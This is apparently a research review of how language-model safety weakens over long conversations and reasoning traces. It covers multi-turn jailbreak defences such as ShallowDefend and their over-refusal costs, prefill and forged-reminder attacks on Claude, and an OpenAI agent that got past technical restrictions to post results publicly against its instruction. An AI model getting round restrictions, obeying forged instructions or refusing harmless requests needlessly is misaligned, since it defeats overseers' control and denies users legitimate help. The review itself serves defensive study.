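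$$e^{B\cdot C}(C\cdot D-C\cdot B)+n\,e^{B\cdot B}(B\cdot D-B\cdot B)>0$$

Solving for $n$ gives the tipping point:

$$n^*=\frac{C\cdot B-C\cdot D}{B\cdot D-B\cdot B}\;e^{B\cdot C-B\cdot B}$$

If the conversation already favours bad text ($C\cdot D>C\cdot B$), the model switches to it immediately. If the conversation favours good text but $B\cdot D$ is larger than $B\cdot B$, each good passage makes bad text more favoured, and the model switches after $n^*$ passages, rounded up. If $B\cdot D$ is smaller, each good passage keeps good text favoured and the model never switches.

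The paper illustrates this with $C=(0.4,\,-0.3)$, $B=(0.8,\,0)$ and $D=(0.9,\,0.5)$. The conversation has a larger dot product with good text (0.32) than with bad text (0.21), but good text has a larger dot product with bad text (0.72) than with itself (0.64). The formula gives just under 1, so the model switches to bad text after one good passage. If the gap between the conversation's two dot products were four times as large and everything else stayed the same, the model would switch after four good passages.

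Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, tested seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters on three questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 excluding two borderline cases. This is much easier than predicting exactly when a delayed switch will happen. The forecast also uses the first token of the model's answer.

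Most of the switches were immediate, so always predicting an immediate switch also works well. In the earlier test of six of these models, that guess was right in 13 of 18 cases and the formula in 16. A method that is right 72% of the time, as the guess was, would get at least 16 right by luck about 9% of the time, even if the cases were independent. The models were GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, none of which was trained to be a safe assistant. For modern chatbots, Johnson and Huo mainly point to similarities between the theory and published reports of harmful answers.

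They also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm. A reply was more likely to be undesirable if a larger part of the earlier conversation had been undesirable (odds ratio 4.7) or if the user's last message was (2.7). Conversation length made no clear difference (1.04). This is evidence against length alone as the cause, but it doesn't test the formula, because the analysis used message labels rather than the models' internal vectors. Autoregressive consistency would also predict that undesirable text leads to more of it.

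The same data offer little support for a lasting switch. Undesirable replies clustered, but the correlation between one reply and the next within a conversation was only 0.09, compared with −0.07 after random shuffling. If conversations typically switched once and stayed bad, the correlation should be much closer to 1.

### Gradual drift, settling or a sudden switch

Lu and colleagues' curves are averages over many conversations, so the gradual drift they seem to show could come from sudden drops at different turns. If each of 100 conversations dropped from the assistant's range to a much lower value at a random turn between 1 and 15, the average would still slope down steadily. Publishing the curve for every conversation would help settle whether the drift is gradual.

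Ko and Geiping's results and Dongre and colleagues' model of bounded drift both suggest that drift levels off, but neither study clearly shows that a conversation returns to its earlier level after being disturbed. The evidence for a sudden switch is weakest for current chatbots, because the direct tests used small models without safety training.

The best-supported explanation is that a model's position mostly depends on what the conversation is about. If so, drift would look gradual when a user slowly becomes more distressed and sudden when the subject changes abruptly, and it could reverse. One of Lu and colleagues' case studies began with an instruction to play an unethical character, and Qwen answered several harmful requests. A series of ordinary practical questions then brought its projection back into the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently complied before, but it refused the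 next harmful request in half of the repeated attempts. Without a jailbreak, the three models gave harmful answers to such questions at most 4.5% of the time, so the earlier conversation probably still had an effect that the projection didn't capture.

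## A safety decision written before every reply

A model can stay in its trained character and still help with something harmful if the user spreads the request over several harmless-looking messages. In *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Davis propose that the model write a safety decision before each reply. The opening of an answer strongly influences the rest, so they want the defender to choose it before the conversation can push it towards agreement.

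Before each reply, the model writes one line about what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, followed by a decision, "comply" or "refuse". A system prompt specifies this format, so a model can use it without training. The decision acts as a hard prefix to the reply and, like a repeated assistant header, is always close to the text it has to influence.

### Training on the final decision

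Ma and colleagues then train the model with reinforcement learning on scripted dialogues. Half of the dialogues are attacks that work towards a harmful request, and half are ordinary conversations of similar form and length. The researchers know in advance which dialogues are harmful, so a simple rule can replace a judge. If $\ell$ is the model's decision at the final turn $T$, $g$ is the correct decision and $a_T$ is the reply, the reward is

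$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell = g \text{ and } a_T \text{ is not empty} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Without the condition on $a_T$, the model could earn the reward on harmful dialogues by writing "refuse" and then stopping. The rule doesn't depend on the reply's content, so a model could also write "refuse" and help anyway. The safety tests would detect this, because their judges see only the reply, and Ma and colleagues found no sign of it.

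For each dialogue, the model produces 16 versions of its side of the conversation, and training compares their rewards. If 12 versions end with the correct decision, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each version's score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so correct versions score +0.58 and wrong ones −1.73. If all 16 versions end with the same decision, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that dialogue.

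Only the final turn counts toward the reward because the attack makes its harmful request there. A reward for every turn would mostly measure easy decisions about harmless messages. Spreading the reward over all turns made Llama 3.1 8B less safe, though it also refused fewer harmless requests. The rule also sets only one correct decision per dialogue, and for an attack that decision is "refuse", which would be the wrong response to a harmless first message.

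A second version of the method uses a harmfulness classifier as the judge and adds a third option, redirecting the user to something safe. The rule can't handle that option, because refusing and redirecting are both acceptable responses to a harmful request.

### Safer replies, though human-written attacks often still work

The evaluation used 3,738 dialogues from five benchmarks. For AdvBench and HarmBench, the researchers turned lists of harmful requests into dialogues, using the same five families of attack as in training but different requests. MultiBreak, CoSafe and MHJ contain multi-turn attacks that were absent from training, and people wrote the ones in MHJ. GPT-5 mini judged whether the final reply was safe. The table shows results for the rule-based version, along with refusals of harmless requests on two over-refusal tests, XSTest and XSB.

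| Model | Measure (%) | Original model | Format only | Format and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe replies, average of five benchmarks | 59.9 | 66.3 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe replies, human-written attacks | 38.0 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless XSTest requests refused | 10.0 | 8.0 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless XSB requests refused | 30.0 | 33.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Safe replies, average of five benchmarks | 46.1 | 71.8 | 93.4 |
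| Qwen3 8B | Safe replies, human-written attacks | 22.3 | 46.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Harmless XSTest requests refused | 7.2 | 14.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Harmless XSB requests refused | 15.6 | 37.9 | 56.8 |

The trained models did much worse against human-written attacks than the average suggests. These attacks still succeeded 41.5% of the time on Llama and 24.8% on Qwen, while on the other four benchmarks the models gave safe replies at least 96% of the time. Human-written attacks are probably the best guide to what a determined person could do.

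The exact figures depend on the judge. With five other judges, the trained Llama model scores between 69% and 78% on the human-written attacks, and the trained Qwen model between 79% and 89%. The improvement over the original models is more consistent, with gains of at least 17 points for Llama and 34 for Qwen with every judge.

Other training methods achieved much of the improvement without a written decision. Ma and colleagues trained six such methods on the same data, and the best averaged 86.3% on Llama and 85.7% on Qwen. On the human-written attacks, a method called MTSA reached 70.9% on Qwen, close enough to 75.2% that the difference could be due to chance.

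The results don't show how long the protection lasts. The dialogues in training had at most seven turns, and the published scores aren't broken down by length. The attacks are also fixed scripts, so the simulated user never adapts to a refusal. The model's earlier decisions stay in the text it reads, so in a longer conversation, a long run of "comply" decisions might make another one more likely. Training on the final turn should teach the model to break such a pattern, though.

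### Whether the cost is modest

On XSB, both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests. The refusal rate nearly doubled on Llama and more than tripled on Qwen. Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as "modest", which is a poor description of these results. In their appendix, they call the increase in over-refusal "a real cost rather than noise".

XSB is designed to provoke needless refusals, so users with everyday questions would see far fewer of them. But a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a crime might see many. For Qwen, more than half of the increase in needless refusals came from the format alone, before any training. Asking a model to check every message for harmful intent may be enough to make it refuse more harmless requests.

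The training data may explain much of the rest. The harmless dialogues came from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, which probably contains few harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model could therefore learn to refuse anything that sounds dangerous without losing much reward. Adding more UltraChat dialogues reduced over-refusal only slightly, which fits this explanation. Harmless dialogues on sensitive subjects might work better, but the study didn't include any.

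"Modest" is a fairer description of the effect on ordinary conversation. On a ten-point test, Llama's score fell from 6.20 to 5.86, which is within the margin of error, and Qwen's rose from 6.08 to 7.36. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and similar abilities changed by less than a point on average. However, in the ability tests the models completed plain text outside the chat format, without first writing an assessment or decision, so the results can't show whether the format makes a chatbot's answers worse.

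Over-refusal can be reduced by accepting somewhat less safety. On Qwen, the version with the classifier as judge refused 42.6% of the XSB requests and gave safe replies to 87.6% of attacks. MUSE-D, the best competing method on that model, performed almost the same, refusing 40.9% of the requests and replying safely to 85.7% of attacks.

### How much the decision controls

Ma and colleagues ran two experiments meant to show that the defence works through the written decision. In the first, they adapted Qi and colleagues' divergence curve. They measured how differently the trained model and the format-only model predicted each token of the original model's reply to the last message of each attack. The difference was spread over the positions where the assessment usually appears, peaked near where the decision usually appears, and then faded. They conclude that training has moved the safety-relevant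 change out of the opening refusal and into the assessment and decision.

The measurement supports this only indirectly, because the original model's reply contains no assessment or decision. At those positions, the models were predicting the words of an ordinary answer. Measuring the difference on text that contains a decision would test this more directly.

Overwriting the decision gives clearer evidence. For 104 final messages from attacks, the researchers replaced the model's assessment and decision with their own text, ending in "refuse" or "comply", and let the model write the reply. When the text ended in "refuse", the untrained models gave a safe reply every time. This resembles how the base models continued a refusal once someone had written its opening. When the text ended in "comply", the untrained models' safety fell sharply.

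After a forced "comply", the trained models stayed much safer than the untrained ones, and the trained Llama model was about as safe as when it made its own decision. Ma and colleagues call the decision a "causal control point", which is true of the untrained models. But it can't be the only thing that keeps the trained Llama model's replies safe, so training must also have changed how the model replies.

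The decision still seems to matter during training. When the researchers trained Llama without the decision line, safety fell on all five benchmarks with the classifier as judge. On the human-written attacks, it fell below that of the original model. Leaving out the assessment instead reduced safety much less, although over-refusal rose. Perhaps committing to a decision helps the model learn safer replies, which then no longer depend entirely on the decision.

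A "refuse" decision doesn't protect the rest of the reply if someone else inserts harmful text. When the researchers forced a refusal and then prefilled the start of a harmful answer, a few tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. Trained Llama lost its safety gradually as the prefill grew, but training helped Qwen very little. Lyu and colleagues found the same weakness in interrupted refusals. *ShallowDefend* assumes an attacker who controls only the user's messages, which is realistic for a hosted chatbot that doesn't accept prefills.

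Random sampling is a smaller danger. On direct harmful requests, the untrained Llama model occasionally switched to "comply" when the sampling settings varied, and about two-thirds of those replies were harmful. The trained models almost never switched.

### Safety statements before a long reasoning trace

In *ShallowDefend*, the reply immediately follows the decision. Many newer models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, so a safety statement at the start of the trace has to keep its influence for much longer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this on four open reasoning models with 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, including many difficult cases.

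SafePath, one of the methods tested, puts a short safety statement at the start of the reasoning. The table shows its effect on the final answers.

| Model | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 86.9 → 68.2 | 6.0 → 13.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 70.6 → 30.7 | 21.2 → 49.1 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 47.3 → 31.9 | 38.5 → 71.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.5 → 22.5 | 44.9 → 48.8 |

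The statement clearly affects the final answer but doesn't determine it. Qwen still answered more than two-thirds of the harmful requests. On Phi-4, the statement reduced harmful answers but increased needless refusals by about twice as many percentage points, so it made the model more cautious in general rather than better at recognising harm.

Adding reminders later in the reasoning was no better overall. SafeRemind, the method in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026), inserts a safety reminder at points where the model seems about to settle on a course of action. On Olmo, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS, its results were within about five points of SafePath's on both measures. Qwen still answered 80.8% of harmful requests with SafeRemind, compared with 68.2% with SafePath. If distance had been the main thing weakening the opening statement, later reminders should have helped more.

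Another explanation, from Ri and colleagues, is that the outcome is largely settled before the reasoning begins. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of the trace. Given one request the model would later refuse and one it would answer, the classifier ranked them correctly 84–95% of the time, depending on the model. The first token itself revealed almost nothing about the outcome. An early signal is not necessarily a fault, because many requests are obviously harmful or harmless.

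To find out whether the reasoning could still change the outcome, they cut each trace short at various points and generated eight final answers from each shortened trace. If a fraction $q$ of the answers are refusals, the disagreement among them is

$$V = 4q(1-q)$$

$V$ is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After 20% of the trace, its average was below 0.2. With eight answers, the smallest nonzero value of $V$ is about 0.44, which occurs when one answer differs from the rest ($q = 1/8$). More than half of the shortened traces must therefore have produced eight answers of the same kind.

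Low disagreement at one point doesn't prove that the outcome stays the same after it. A trace could consistently lead to refusals 20% of the way through and to harmful answers at the end. But comparing the models with reasoning on and off also suggests that reasoning rarely changes much. The usual outcome was the same for 70–97% of requests, and where it differed, no model became better on both harmful and harmless requests.

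Earlier, *SafeChain* (2025) similarly found that versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave their safest answers when they skipped reasoning. But forcing them to reason for longer also made their answers safer, so reasoning can sometimes correct a bad start. Harmless-looking reasoning can also precede a harmful answer, so *Chain of Risk* (2026) scores the reasoning trace and the answer separately on 20 safety principles.

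These findings make the results for Qwen3 8B in *ShallowDefend* harder to interpret, because the model reasons privately before it writes its assessment and decision. The decision line may partly record an outcome the model had already reached.

Training might give the reasoning more influence over the reply, but the usual methods don't seem to achieve this. Ri and colleagues tried six of them on all four models, and none of the 24 combinations reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals. Peng and colleagues did reduce both with a method not among the six, which trains models to recover from unsafe and overcautious reasoning.

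### Multi-turn safety in frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable available, start out much safer than the original Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that without a system prompt the model responded harmlessly to 99.3% of risky single messages about suicide and self-harm and 99.7% of harmful ones about elections. Results were lower in multi-turn tests on the same subjects. The table gives the percentage of conversations that Anthropic rated appropriate, first without a system prompt and then with the one used on claude.ai, its chat service.

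| Model | Self-harm (%) | Elections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 60 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 → 90 | 91 → 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63 → 90 | 91 → 87 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58 → 100 | 88 → 93 |

An inappropriate response could confirm a user's fears about seeking help while still discouraging self-harm, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of conversations ended in dangerous advice. The percentages therefore can't be compared with the safety scores in *ShallowDefend*. The self-harm tests also have margins of error of up to 14 points either way.

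Even so, the system prompt made a large difference on self-harm, between 21 and 42 points. Anthropic had written instructions on self-harm, including one against describing it as effective, and extended them shortly before launching Fable 5.1. A hard prefix can evidently still improve a current model's behaviour over several turns when it addresses the problem directly. These rates cover whole conversations, so they don't show whether the effect weakens towards the end. The prompt made no clear difference on elections, where the models already did well.

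Refusing repeatedly isn't always enough either. In one election test, a user kept rephrasing a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 declined each time, but in its refusals it described how someone could put such a list together. A rule that checked only for the decision to refuse would have counted this as a success.

Multi-turn safety also doesn't improve evenly from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 as its top model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors on November 9.

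## How ChatGPT and Claude handle long conversations

To keep their chatbots safe in long conversations, OpenAI gives ChatGPT short notes about earlier warning signs, and Anthropic sends Claude a reminder of its instructions. Both companies can study far more real conversations than outside researchers can, but they have published little about how often safeguards fail or how the risk changes as conversations get longer.

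### OpenAI's warning

In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. That month, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

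The statement is good evidence that the problem occurs in a deployed chatbot, since OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate it. But OpenAI did not say why the safeguards weaken, how often they fail or how long a conversation must be before they weaken. The hotline example could involve any of the four failures that make long conversations hard to interpret, including fading influence and pressure from the user's own messages.

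Small risks also add up over many replies, as they did in SysBench, even if the model doesn't change. At a constant 0.1% risk per reply, the chance of at least one violation is about 1% over 10 replies and 26% over 300. OpenAI's wording suggests that the risk per reply also rises as conversations get longer, but confirming this would require failure rates at different conversation lengths.

OpenAI also runs classifiers that block replies that go against the model's safety training, though it acknowledged that they sometimes underestimate how serious the content is. A harmful reply reaches the user only when both the model and the classifier fail, so the model alone may fail more often than users notice.

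The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times more often than he did, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. That count doesn't separate harmful replies from attempts to direct him to help, or show whether the replies got worse over time.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. The company also said the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. However, OpenAI's next set of results suggests that the problem is not nearly solved.

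### Safety summaries

OpenAI published those results in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). The update deals with requests that look harmless on their own but not in context. For example, a question about a medicine is routine from most people but alarming from someone who talked about suicide an hour earlier.

Sometimes the warning sign is in a separate conversation, which the model would not normally see. OpenAI introduced safety summaries to address this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short, factual notes about earlier context that matters for safety. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, which for now means suicide, self-harm or harm to others. They are not meant for personalisation or as a general memory. Mental health experts advised on when to create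 a summary, how much earlier context matters and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use this context, for example by calming the situation, withholding dangerous details or suggesting something safer. To test the changes, OpenAI simulated difficult high-risk conversations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. It reported the improvements but not the rates before or after the changes.

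However, a rate can't exceed 100%, so each improvement limits how high the earlier rate could have been. If a 50% improvement means the new rate is one and a half times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was at most 67%. If it means a rise of 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. The last two columns of the table show the limit under each reading.

| Test | Risk | Reported improvement | Highest possible earlier rate, relative gain | Highest possible earlier rate, gain in points |
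|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long conversation | Harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several conversations | Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Several conversations | Harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

Each figure appears to be relative to the same kind of test before the update. The figures for several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI doesn't name the model behind the figures for one long conversation.

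On either reading, ChatGPT had previously failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long self-harm tests. The 95% figure from October 2025 must come from easier tests or a different standard. OpenAI designed the May tests to be challenging, so they don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

The results also don't show how much the summaries contributed. Within one conversation, the model can already read the earlier messages, so the new training may account for most of the gain. Across several conversations, a summary gives the model information it would otherwise lack, but that benefit isn't evidence that a safeguard lasts longer within a single chat.

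In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless request as risky in a later conversation. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. A better test of over-refusal would use people who had, for example, discussed a friend's suicide and later asked an innocent question about medicines.

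### Anthropic's long-conversation reminder

Anthropic's method is closer to the repeated prompts that helped briefly in Leins and colleagues' experiment. In its April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published in *System Prompts*, Anthropic describes a "long_conversation_reminder" that it adds to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions. Claude should follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise continue normally.

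The long-conversation reminder is one of six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may send when a message triggers a classifier or another condition is met. The prompt doesn't include the reminder's wording or the conversation length that triggers it. It also doesn't specify whether old reminders stay in Claude's context, which would affect how much they accumulate.

Anthropic has kept the reminder in later prompts. It appears in the September 1 prompt on the German documentation page *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and in the November 9 prompts on two Indonesian pages, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026). All three models have successors, so these prompts don't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5 receives the reminder.

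The published prompts are also incomplete. On its current index page, *System prompts*, Anthropic explains that it publishes one version for each current model and uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recounts asking Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that its published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to extra blocks of instructions that depend on which features are active, though a model can be wrong about its own instructions.

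The November prompts for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 also cover a danger that a general reminder might miss: a user asking for help with a weapon in small steps. Claude should judge all the help it has given in the conversation, and stop if the total amounts to a weapon design or an attack plan. Anthropic adds that "past assistance is not authorization", which opposes a model's tendency to continue as it has begun. The April prompt for Opus 4.7 had no such rule.

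The multi-turn results in Anthropic's system cards compare performance with and without the claude.ai prompt, so they don't show what the reminder adds. A direct test would run the same long conversations with and without the reminder and score the replies that follow.

### Complaints about the reminder

Users have complained about an earlier version of Claude's reminders. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, the writer Bernard Fitzgerald quotes instructions that told Claude not to begin with praise, to point out flaws in the user's ideas and to watch for signs of mania or psychosis. Users could read these instructions in Claude's visible reasoning. Fitzgerald argues that they turned Claude from a collaborator into a suspicious critic and made people feel watched. One user he quotes reported that every long conversation became a discussion of how annoying the reminders were.

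The essay is polemical, and Fitzgerald offers no data for his claims of psychological harm. The quoted wording does make plausible his complaint that the same text appeared whatever the conversation was about. Someone debugging a program has little need for a check on whether they are losing touch with reality. His main proposal, to hide safety measures from users, would stop them from reading the instructions but would also leave them without an explanation when Claude's tone changed.

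The complaints may be indirect evidence of drift. The April prompt for Opus 4.7 contains a passage on mania and psychosis that is almost identical to the one Fitzgerald quotes, so the reminder seems to repeat instructions that Claude can already have from the start of the conversation. If repeating them changes Claude's tone sharply, Claude may have stopped following them. Alternatively, an instruction may affect Claude more strongly just before the reply than at the beginning, and Claude may then overdo it. Measuring how well Claude follows those instructions before the first reminder would help distinguish the two explanations.

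Anthropic has since added a related instruction to the prompts for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, telling Claude to raise concerns about a user's mental health kindly, without reviewing the conversation or its own earlier behaviour. This could reduce the discussions users complained about, although Anthropic doesn't give that as its reason.

Strange behaviour in a long session may not come from a reminder. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reported that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand the cause. ChatGPT also suggests breaks during very long sessions, but OpenAI designed it to do so.

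### Forged reminders

Because the reminder is part of the user's message, a user can write a fake one. In the Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 prompts, Anthropic warns Claude that users can put text inside tags at the end of their messages and claim it comes from Anthropic, so Claude should be cautious if such text conflicts with its values. Anthropic also promises never to send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions.

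This lets Claude reject any reminder that loosens its restrictions without having to identify who wrote it. If Claude does this, a forged reminder can only make it more careful. That could still be a nuisance, for example if someone pastes in a document containing a fake warning and Claude refuses to discuss it.

The rule's weak point is its position in the system prompt, at the start of the conversation. Claude needs the rule most in a long conversation, when the system prompt may have lost influence. Training could make the rule more durable, and so could sending reminders through a channel that users can't write in. Anthropic's prompts don't include data on how often forged reminders succeed.

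### Recovering after a conversation has gone wrong

Anthropic has tested whether newer Claude models can change course in a conversation that an older Claude model has already handled badly. In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic describes having newer models continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide and self-harm, which users had shared as feedback. The newer model reads the older model's replies as its own. Anthropic calls this prefilling, although it supplies whole earlier replies instead of the start of an answer.

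The table shows the percentage of appropriate responses, along with results for single messages that involve clear risk and for simulated multi-turn conversations. All tests ran without a system prompt.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Simulated multi-turn conversation | 56 | 78 | 86 |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 36 | 73 | 91 |

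The single-message scores barely differ, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the large improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5. The gap between the first two rows doesn't measure the effect of length, because the multi-turn tests also required Claude to ask clarifying questions and offer resources without being overbearing, a higher standard than giving one safe reply.

The last row shows that a bad history doesn't have to determine the next reply. Opus 4.5 recovered in most cases, even without system prompt instructions. Recovering from another model's mistakes may be somewhat easier than recovering from its own, because the other model's replies may be less natural for Opus 4.5 to continue. Anthropic also notes that the older models handled these conversations badly only some of the time.

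The models recovered from flattery much less often. In a similar test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not chosen these conversations for their bad replies, so some may have needed little correction, but it still saw considerable room for improvement. It attributes Haiku's higher score to training that encouraged pushback, which users could find excessive. Complaints about the reminder reflect the same conflict between warmth and criticism.

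### An agent that posted its results publicly

Long tasks can cause similar problems when nobody is talking to the model. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes an internal model it built to work alone for very long periods. The model found a significant improvement while taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

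OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's private messaging system. The model instead followed the contest's instructions and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, despite technical restrictions meant to prevent outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

OpenAI presents this case as an example of persistence, and its comparison with earlier models supports that explanation over forgetting. The earlier models gave up on the GitHub submission because they couldn't get past the restrictions, so they apparently would have ignored the Slack instruction too. The new model got past the restrictions. The conflict between two instructions therefore explains the behaviour better than the length of the task, although the length gave the model more time to keep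 trying.

Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI reports that its models "were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", meaning long runs of work. OpenAI says that training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer, but the company published no figures for the size of the effect or the lengths it tested.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. This is a rough test, because the model didn't necessarily repeat the same actions. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later,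 had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

Neither the replays nor the later use shows whether the model would have obeyed the Slack instruction if reminded of it just before posting. If a reminder had stopped the public post, forgetting would be a likely cause. If the model had posted publicly anyway, the problem would be how it chooses between conflicting instructions, and repeating one of them would do little to solve that.
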